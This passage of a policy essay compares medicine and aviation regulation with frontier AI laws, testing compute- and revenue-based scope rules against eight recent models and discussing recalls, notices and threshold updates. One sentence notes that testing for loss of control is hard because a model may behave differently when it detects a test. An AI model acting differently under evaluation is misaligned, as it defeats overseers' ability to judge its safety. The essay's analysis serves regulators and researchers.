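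The MAX did have to be tested, but reviewers examined its changes part by part and missed their combined effect. The same could happen with an AI model that its developer presents as an update. GLM-5.3 was far better than GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, although its name makes it sound like a minor revision. The EU's lighter path for "similarly safe or safer" models helps by requiring a comparison for each risk, but the developer makes that comparison itself. A regulator could ask for a short set of tests on the whole updated model, with its usual tools connected, before accepting it as a variant.

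Amodei's proposal also leaves open whether a government agency like the FAA or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects would do the testing. Either could lack independence. The FAA depended on people whose employer wanted the MAX approved, and an outside tester that a developer chooses and pays would be under some of the same pressure.

### The regimes side by side

| Question | Medicines | Aircraft | Frontier AI laws and proposals |
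|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers testing? | Any new drug, before sale, with a separate permission for human trials | Any new design outside the lighter classes | A compute, capability or company-size threshold |
| Who is exempt, and why? | Pharmacists serving one patient, because approving each mixture is impractical, and sellers of familiar ingredients | People who mostly endanger themselves, and makers of aircraft that can do limited damage | Usually small developers, to spare them the cost, and open-weight developers under the White House framework |
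| What happens to modified products? | The maker needs advance approval for changes that could substantially affect quality or safety | Anyone making a major change needs approval, and an extensive one needs a new type certificate | It varies, and the EU goes by the modifier's share of compute |
| Can the regulator get a product back? | Partly, if patients haven't used it yet | Yes, by grounding the fleet | A closed model can go offline, but published weights can't |

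Neither medicines law nor aviation law exempts a product because its maker gives it away or publishes how it works. A charity that gives away a new drug still needs approval for it. The grounds for exemption are that the product is familiar, can do little damage or reaches few people, or that the people at risk have agreed. Both open-weight and closed models can meet any of these conditions.

Both regimes also classify a modification by its likely effect on safety. A small change to how a sterile drug is produced can require approval in advance, while a cosmetic change to its packaging may only have to be mentioned in an annual report. The EU's one-third rule for AI instead classifies a modification by the amount of compute used to make it.

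Aviation law also covers companies that modify aircraft they didn't make. A workshop that wants to sell a new engine installation for another manufacturer's plane applies for its own certificate covering the change. A similar rule could suit companies that sell fine-tuned versions of frontier models. But certification depends on mechanics and aircraft owners refusing uncertified parts, and people who want a model without safeguards will look for an uncertified version.

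### What a recall can achieve

The outbreak data show that recalling a physical product can limit the harm it causes. NECC recalled the three batches the day after health officials told it about the infections, but clinics had already used most of the steroid. Smith and colleagues estimate that the recall recovered 3,150 of the 29,641 millilitres shipped, or about 11%, nearly all of it from the newest batch. The recall still prevented an estimated 153 cases of meningitis.

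The whole response averted an estimated 124 deaths, about 43 through the recall and about 81 through earlier diagnosis and treatment after officials had contacted patients and told doctors what to look for. The estimate applies the early death rate of 28% to the 153 prevented cases and to 290 patients who were diagnosed later and survived. It assumes that later patients would otherwise have died at the same rate as the first ones, who were sicker when they reached a doctor.

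Warnings therefore seem to have saved more lives than getting the product back. Officials could still warn about a dangerous open-weight model, for example by telling software companies which flaws it can exploit or asking firms that make DNA to order to watch for particular sequences. A regulator that covers open-weight models should plan these warnings in advance. But unlike the contaminated vials, which would have run out within months even without a recall, copies of a model can be used indefinitely.

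Grounding works better than a drug recall because aircraft are few, large and registered. In March 2019 regulators around the world stopped 387 MAX planes from flying, and the American ban lasted 20 months. But grounding helps only if regulators decide to use it. After the first crash, an FAA analysis had estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency warned pilots but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

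A closed model can go offline faster than either. According to *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on a Tuesday in June 2026 and had withdrawn it by Friday, after the Commerce Department restricted foreign access. The model had returned by 2 July, when Kahn (2026) published *Anthropic’s Fable model is back*. Anthropic could withdraw the model only because the weights were still on servers it controlled.

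Aviation regulators can tolerate some mistakes in certification because they can ground the fleet afterwards. Open weights can't be recalled once released, so anyone who models rules for them on aviation law has to require more of the testing before release than aviation does.

### Hazards that are harder to measure

Carpenter and Ezell object to an FDA for AI mainly because drug approval depends on conditions AI doesn't yet meet. A molecule is the same in every patient, so researchers can pool results from thousands of people. They also know most of what can go wrong, and for harms such as liver damage they have standard measurements and decades of statistics. With AI, people keep modifying the product, and the harms that worry lawmakers most have never happened, so nobody can calculate how often they would occur.

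Adversarial testing of AI models has been compared to the stress tests that financial regulators run. Testers tend to examine the scenarios they have already thought of. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators' stress tests didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

Amodei also worries about fixed lists of requirements. From experience with Anthropic's own safety policy, he expects that rules that turn out to matter little could take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list. He says this is why Anthropic supported only transparency laws in 2025, and that the dangers are now clear enough to go further.

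His case is stronger for cyberattacks than for the other three dangers. Testers can already count how many steps of a simulated attack a model completes and compare it with other models. They have much less evidence for biological weapons, because nobody can run the full experiment, and for loss of control, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. A law could therefore let a cyber score decide whether a release goes ahead, and treat the weaker tests as evidence for experts to weigh.

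Aviation's numerical standards are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them. When a company calculates that a failure will happen once in a billion hours, one wrong assumption can make the result wrong, as Boeing's assumption about how pilots would react did. Regulators still find such numbers useful because a company has to write down its assumptions to produce them, and someone else can then check those assumptions. AI developers could likewise state what they assume an attacker would need to cause real damage with their model's help.

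### Standards that don't exist yet

A drug maker applies for approval of a particular use, and the FDA weighs the benefits and risks for the patients who will take the drug. A general-purpose model has no particular use, so it is hard to say what "proven safe" would mean, as *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* also argues. A workable test would have to address a narrower question, such as whether the model gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon.

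In the summer of 2026, the government reviewed AI models informally, without an agreed standard. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, describes models that developers held back and later released after government evaluation, and complains that nobody knows what made them too dangerous or what would have made them safe enough. It concludes that the administration may have created an FDA for AI in practice. The complaint is fair, but it applies more to secret standards than to testing. Before they start, drug companies can read FDA guidance on what evidence the agency expects.

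Carpenter and Ezell don't think the lack of standards rules out required testing for AI, because drug regulation also began without them. A 1906 law let the federal government inspect drugs and remove them from the market, but not block them before sale. The government began reviewing drugs before sale in 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people. Companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. Methods for clinical trials improved alongside the law, partly because companies needed results that a regulator would accept. If AI follows the same pattern, testing requirements should come before mature tests.

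The problem with this reply is that drug regulation needed most of a century and several disasters to reach its present form. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst AI risks could arrive before regulators have learned how to measure them. Learning from mistakes is even riskier when model weights are published. A law could start with the few tests that work reasonably well, require developers to report results in a common format, and add tests as researchers validate them.

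Testing rules also require people to run the tests. CAISI, the US testing body, had about 30 staff in May 2026 and had received $30 million since 2024, according to America First Policy Institute figures reported by Federal News Network. It had completed 40 evaluations by then. The institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, wanted CAISI to receive $50 million to $100 million a year. By comparison, American government agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, according to Carpenter and Ezell.

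Charging applicants, as medicines law does, is one answer to the long queues Sacks predicts. In 1992 Congress let the FDA collect fees from drug companies, and the agency used the money to hire reviewers and committed to target dates. Review times fell considerably over the following years. Critics worry that an agency becomes too eager to please the companies that fund it. For AI, the fee could rise with the developer's revenue, so a start-up with an open-weight frontier model would pay little.

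Regulators shouldn't rely on companies to finish testing their products after release. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, whose makers had committed to 85 further studies. Five years later, they had completed 26. The FDA can threaten to withdraw a drug if its maker ignores such a promise. Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, so a promise to test it later should count for very little in the decision to allow its release.

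### Companies that move abroad

An AI developer could escape strict rules by moving to a country with lax ones. Carpenter and Ezell think common international rules would probably matter far more for AI than for medicines, because the harm from an AI model could spread so widely. They see drug approval as an encouraging precedent. European countries long had weaker rules than the United States, but they tightened them instead of pulling American standards down, and many observers now consider Europe's rules the stricter of the two.

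This is surely partly because drug regulators control access to their own markets. A company that tested its drug badly in one country couldn't sell it in another without satisfying the regulator there, so it had little to gain from weaker rules. The same pressure applies to an AI developer that wants to sell hosted access in Europe or America, but not to one that is content to upload its weights for anyone anywhere to download.

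## Checking a draft rule against real models and keeping it current

A drafter can find many of a scope rule's mistakes before it becomes law by applying it to models that already exist:

1. Write down which models the rule is meant to cover, in terms of what they can do.
2. List recent models, including some close to each threshold and some that took a lot of compute but perform poorly.
3. Record each model's compute and test scores at release, and its developer's finances.
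4. Apply the rule's exact wording to each model.
5. Count the models it wrongly exempts and wrongly covers, then repeat the count with the uncertain figures raised and lowered.

The goal has to come first, because anyone who picks it after seeing the results can make almost any rule look good.

### Eight models and four rules

The goal in this trial is to cover every general-purpose model that is no more than a year behind the best one at release, the definition that Brundage and colleagues use. A model should therefore be covered if it scored at least as high as the best model available a year before its release. The table gives that earlier score in brackets. All scores come from a general capability index that Epoch AI published in September 2026, on which the best models have gained about 14 points a year.

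The trial compares four rules:

- **Rule A:** more than 10^25 FLOP
- **Rule B:** more than 10^26 FLOP, and company revenue above $500 million, including affiliates
- **Rule C:** Anthropic's test, which requires more than 10^25 FLOP and either AI revenue above $500 million or AI research spending above $1 billion
- **Rule D:** closed models at the state of the art

The White House framework, on which Rule D is modeled, gives no number for "state of the art". Here, a model counts as state of the art if its score matches that of the best model then available, within the index's margin of error. Most of the compute figures are Epoch AI's estimates. Results in bold are errors.

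| Model | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Revenue above $500 million? | Score (best a year earlier) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic, US) | Closed | Unknown, probably over 10^26 | Yes | 162.5 (147.1) | Likely in | Likely in | Likely in | In |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot, China) | Open | Unknown, perhaps 1–2 × 10^25 | Unknown | 157.3 (147.5) | Unclear | **Likely out** | Unclear | **Out** |
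| GPT-5 (OpenAI, US) | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25, speculative | Yes | 150.0 (130.0) | In | **Out** | In | In |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek, China) | Open | 9.7 × 10^24, estimated | Unknown | 149.2 (147.1) | **Out** | **Out** | **Out** | **Out** |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot, China) | Open | 5.8 × 10^24, estimated | Unknown | 148.2 (142.7) | **Out** | **Out** | **Out** | **Out** |
| Grok 4 (xAI, US) | Closed | 5.0 × 10^26, speculative | Probably | 146.9 (130.0) | In | Likely in | Likely in | Likely in |
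| Mistral Medium 3.5 (Mistral, France) | Unconfirmed | Unknown | Unknown | 142.5 (147.1) | Unclear | Likely out | Unclear | Out |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, US) | Open | 4.9 × 10^24, estimated | Yes | 140.7 (130.0) | **Out** | **Out** | **Out** | **Out** |
| *Wrongly exempt* | | | | | 3 or 4 | 5 | 3 or 4 | 4 |
| *Wrongly covered* | | | | | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |

A rule should cover seven of the eight models, all except Mistral's. None of the four rules clearly covers any of the open-weight models, although only Rule D mentions weights. Rule B does worst because it exempts all four open-weight models and GPT-5, which was the best model in the world when OpenAI released it.

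The same pattern appears beyond this sample. Epoch AI's estimates for nine leading open-weight models released between May 2025 and April 2026 all fall between 4.0 × 10^24 and 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. This is probably mostly because Chinese developers have fewer chips and have built efficient models. But a threshold of 10^25 FLOP still exempted these models, just as an open-weight exemption would have.

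A threshold of 3 × 10^24 would have covered all nine. It would also cover many others that pose little danger, so it would work only as a trigger for a short notice and quick tests. A drafter who picks a number this way should check it on models that played no part in the choice. For example, 3 × 10^24 would have covered the three 2025 models in the table, and it also covers the two 2026 models with compute estimates, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

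Anthropic's financial conditions don't change any of the settled results. They would matter for Kimi K3 and Mistral Medium 3.5 if those models used more than 10^25 FLOP.

The trial also revealed an ambiguity in Anthropic's wording. The table applies the compute threshold to each model, but the proposal defines which developers are covered, and OpenAI is covered because of its larger models. If the duties extend to everything a covered developer releases, gpt-oss-120b is in scope and Rule C has one fewer error. Anthropic says a developer's regular risk reports should cover all the models it "serves externally", which may not include weights that other people run.

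The low counts of wrongly covered models are weak evidence that a rule is narrow enough, because the sample has only one model that should be exempt. A fuller trial would include more models like Aramco Metabrain AI, an oil company's model that Epoch AI estimates took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A fixed compute threshold can also become too broad over time. A developer that repeated GPT-4's original training run today would use about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and be covered under Rule A. Its model would score about 126, lower than the exempt gpt-oss-20b, which scores about 137.

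The counts also give every error equal weight. A regulator that wrongly exempts a closed model can correct the mistake after release, but all four of Rule D's errors involve open-weight models, which nobody can recall. Brundage and colleagues note that people differ in how many errors of each kind they will accept. They suggest letting technically skilled regulators grant quick exemptions, which makes it safer to start with a broad rule.

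### When the estimates are wrong

Dividing or multiplying every known compute figure by three has different effects on the four rules.

Under Rule A, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b would cross the threshold if their true compute were three times the estimate, and the three clear errors would disappear. GPT-5 and Grok 4 would stay in scope even at a third of their estimates. Under Rule B, tripling GPT-5's estimate would bring it into scope at about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, but the open-weight models would stay out. Under Rule C, tripling would bring in gpt-oss-120b because OpenAI meets the financial conditions, while the results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.5 would depend on their developers' unpublished finances. Rule D's results wouldn't change because it doesn't use compute.

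For the closed models, a factor of three is a lenient test of the rules, since Epoch AI calls its estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative and allows a factor of 30 for such figures. If GPT-5's true figure were 30 times lower than estimated, it would fall outside Rule A too.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is so close to the 10^25 FLOP threshold that small differences in how compute is counted could determine whether a rule covers it. DeepSeek's model card lists 49 billion active parameters and more than 32 trillion training tokens. The usual formula gives 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP for 32 trillion tokens, and the total would pass 10^25 at about 34 trillion. DeepSeek also used reinforcement learning and distillation after pre-training. If those stages added 7% more compute, a rule that counts all training would cover the model.

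Two of the unknowns can be narrowed a little, though a regulator could just ask both companies. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on 32 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek did V4-Pro, its pre-training took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice Rule A's threshold. The only clues for Claude Fable 5 are indirect, such as Epoch AI's speculative figure of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for the older Claude Opus 4. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, gives a guess of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos 5.

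Revenue is uncertain too. xAI merged with the social network X in March 2025, so it probably meets Rule B's revenue condition if affiliates' revenue counts. If only AI revenue counted, Grok 4 might be exempt even though it had the largest known training run.

### When the goal or the scores change

These results depend on the choice of a one-year goal. If the rule only had to cover models no more than six months behind the best, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would narrowly fall outside that goal, with 149.2 points against 150.3 for the best model six months earlier. gpt-oss-120b would also fall outside it. Rules A and C would then wrongly exempt one or two models, Rule D two, and Rule B three. Every rule would still get Kimi K2.5 wrong.

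Epoch AI warns that open-weight developers may tune their models to benchmarks more aggressively than closed developers do, which would make capability scores understate the gap between their models. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro's true score were three points lower, it would be more than a year behind the best model and should be exempt. Kimi K3 has a margin of almost ten points, so the same correction wouldn't change its result. However, the essay *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents* argues that the model's practical performance falls short of its benchmark scores.

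The index also changes as Epoch AI adds tests and models. Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0 in an earlier version and 162.5 in September. A law that relies on an outside index should specify a version, because otherwise a model could move into scope even though neither the model nor the law had changed.

General scores can't show whether a model is dangerous in a particular field, so a regulator with good cyber or biology tests should repeat the trial for each. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) gives UK AISI's results on 70 narrow cyber tasks, which put DeepSeek-V4-Pro between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Those models came out five to eight months earlier, so exempting DeepSeek-V4-Pro would be an error on cyber too under the one-year goal.

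### Five ways to keep a rule current

A rule that passes this kind of trial when lawmakers adopt it can fail a year later. Bommasani and colleagues received more than 60 responses to the draft of their California report. Many agreed that thresholds can't stay fixed, but respondents disagreed about whether compute was worth using at all. Lawmakers have five main ways to update a scope rule.

| Method | Example | Speed | Main risk |
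|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | California's Department of Technology recommends changes to its law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027 | A year, plus the time the legislature takes to act | Legislators ignore the advice |
| Delegated power to change the number | The European Commission can amend the AI Act's 10^25 FLOP, and Parliament and the Council have three months to object | Months | Officials favour certain companies, or never use the power |
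| Case-by-case designation | The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel | Possibly weeks, with no guarantee that it happens before release | Officials single out a company they dislike, or lack the staff to find models |
| A threshold that moves with the frontier | The AI Act defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models | Immediate, once scores are available | A dangerous model drops out because others improve |
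| Expiry date | The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have ended its limits on state law after three years | On the date set | Congress lets a useful rule lapse |

**Scheduled reviews** are the safest method but also the easiest to neglect. A department can recommend a better definition every January, but the definition won't change if the legislature has other priorities and doesn't act. A law can make neglect harder by requiring the legislature to vote on the recommendation, or by letting the new threshold take effect unless legislators reject it.

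The FRONTIER Act allows the responsible official only to raise the thresholds, so even a perfect review couldn't correct the errors in the table. It would be better to require a new test of the rule on the past year's models and publish the error counts.

**Delegated power** is faster. Lawmakers can reduce the risk of abuse by setting limits in the statute, for example by letting an agency raise or lower the threshold by at most a factor of ten without new legislation. The agency should also be able to change the measure, as Bommasani and colleagues recommend. The AI Act partly allows this by letting the Commission add benchmarks and other indicators.

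**Designation** suits an unusual model, such as an efficient one below the compute threshold. But it gives officials discretion over a single company, so its safeguards matter most. Anthropic's proposal would require an agency to hold models of equal capability to the same standards and give developers a fast route to court. Lawmakers could apply those safeguards to designation and also require the agency to explain why it left similar models out.

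A lower compute threshold that triggers only a short notice to the regulator would help it learn about open-weight models in time to designate them before release.

A threshold that moves with the frontier avoids both neglect and favouritism, but a one-day difference in release date can decide whether a model must be tested. In Epoch AI's September figures, the best model in early December 2025 scored 153.1, and one that OpenAI released on 11 December scored 155.1. Under a rule that sets the threshold at the best score from a year earlier, a model that scored 154 would need testing if released on 10 December 2026, but not if released a day later. A regulator can prevent this by updating the threshold twice a year and applying the one in force when training began.

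Fixed spending thresholds also go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A $1 billion threshold might have exempted this leading developer in 2023, but it now spends more than ten times that amount a year. Raising the threshold by a few percent a year for inflation would barely narrow the gap.

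Expiry dates force lawmakers to reconsider a rule, but they also let it lapse through neglect. In July 2023 the US government's security programme for high-risk chemical plants lapsed when Congress failed to extend it, and inspectors lost their power to enforce its standards. A safer design gives the threshold an expiry date but makes the duties permanent. If nobody updates the threshold in time, a fallback definition applies, such as any model no more than a year behind the best. An agency that dislikes the fallback then has a reason to review the threshold on time.

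### Who must give notice, and when

Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP or learning that its model will cross it. The second condition is needed because large clusters can cross the threshold quickly. A developer running 100,000 H100 chips at 50% utilisation performs about 4.3 × 10^24 operations a day and would reach the threshold in less than two and a half days. If it only had to report within two weeks of crossing, it could use about 7 × 10^25 FLOP before notifying the Commission.

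Sometimes a developer can't foresee that it will cross the threshold. It might plan a run of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, like the early results and decide to continue. The two weeks then start when it makes that decision. It might also cross the threshold during reinforcement learning, shortly before release. A developer of open weights could then publish the model before notice was due. A law can prevent this by requiring notice within two weeks or a fixed period before release, whichever comes first.

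Current American rules and bills give less warning. The FRONTIER Act would let developers report on the day of release, and the White House's voluntary framework relies on developers to ask whether their models are covered.

A drafter who wants enough warning to test an open-weight model could require three notices from the developer to the regulator:

- **Before training:** the planned compute, the expected finish date, and whether the developer intends to publish the weights
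- **During training:** any change of plan that takes the model over the threshold, within two weeks of the decision
- **Before release:** the final compute figure and test results, several weeks before anyone outside can download the weights

A company that modifies someone else's model would have to give the same notices if its own training took the model's total compute over the threshold. It needs the original developer's compute figure to work that out, so the regulator should be able to tell it at least how much compute is left before the threshold.

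The regulator also needs a second source of information, since a developer could withhold it. A law could require a cloud company to tell the regulator when one customer's computing use passes a set amount, without inspecting the customer's data. That wouldn't help with developers that own their data centres, such as Google, so inspectors would need access to those companies' records.

### Signs that a rule is failing

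Training runs that stop just short of a threshold are a warning sign of avoidance, but one case is weak evidence. DeepSeek-V4-Pro finished about 3% below 10^25 FLOP on Epoch AI's estimate, and nothing suggests that DeepSeek was aiming for that. Detecting avoidance requires comparing the number of models just below the threshold with the number just above it over several years. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, compiled before the EU's duties began, includes six models between 1.0 × 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If later lists include few models in that range and a cluster just below 10^25, developers are probably adjusting their training to stay out of scope. The same comparison works for companies that report research spending just under $1 billion.

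Another sign is an exempt model that performs as well as covered ones. A regulator could agree in advance to review the rule whenever an exempt model outscores a covered model released in the previous year. Under Rule A, that would have happened in January 2026, when Kimi K2.5 narrowly outscored Grok 4. The difference is within the index's margin of error, but the review would have been worthwhile because Kimi K2.5 used far less compute. An inefficient covered model can also cause the mismatch. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that evaluators didn't find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, despite its record amount of training data.

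A rule can also fail by covering too much. If quick tests clear nine out of ten covered models, and those clearances prove correct, the threshold is probably too low to justify requiring more than quick tests. Frequent designations suggest that the rule covers too little, because a power meant for exceptions has become the main way of finding dangerous models.

If a regulator receives notices about 12 models while public estimates suggest 30 are above the threshold, some developers may be ignoring the law, or the estimates may be wrong. The regulator should contact the developers of the other models and publish the number of notices it receives each year, so that outside researchers can make the same comparison.

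The regulator should review incidents involving exempt models even when the damage is small. If police find that criminals used an exempt open-weight model in a cyberattack, the regulator should establish whether a pre-release test would have detected the model's ability to help with the attack. If so, the regulator should look for other exempt models with the same ability and warn likely targets, because changing the threshold will affect only future releases.
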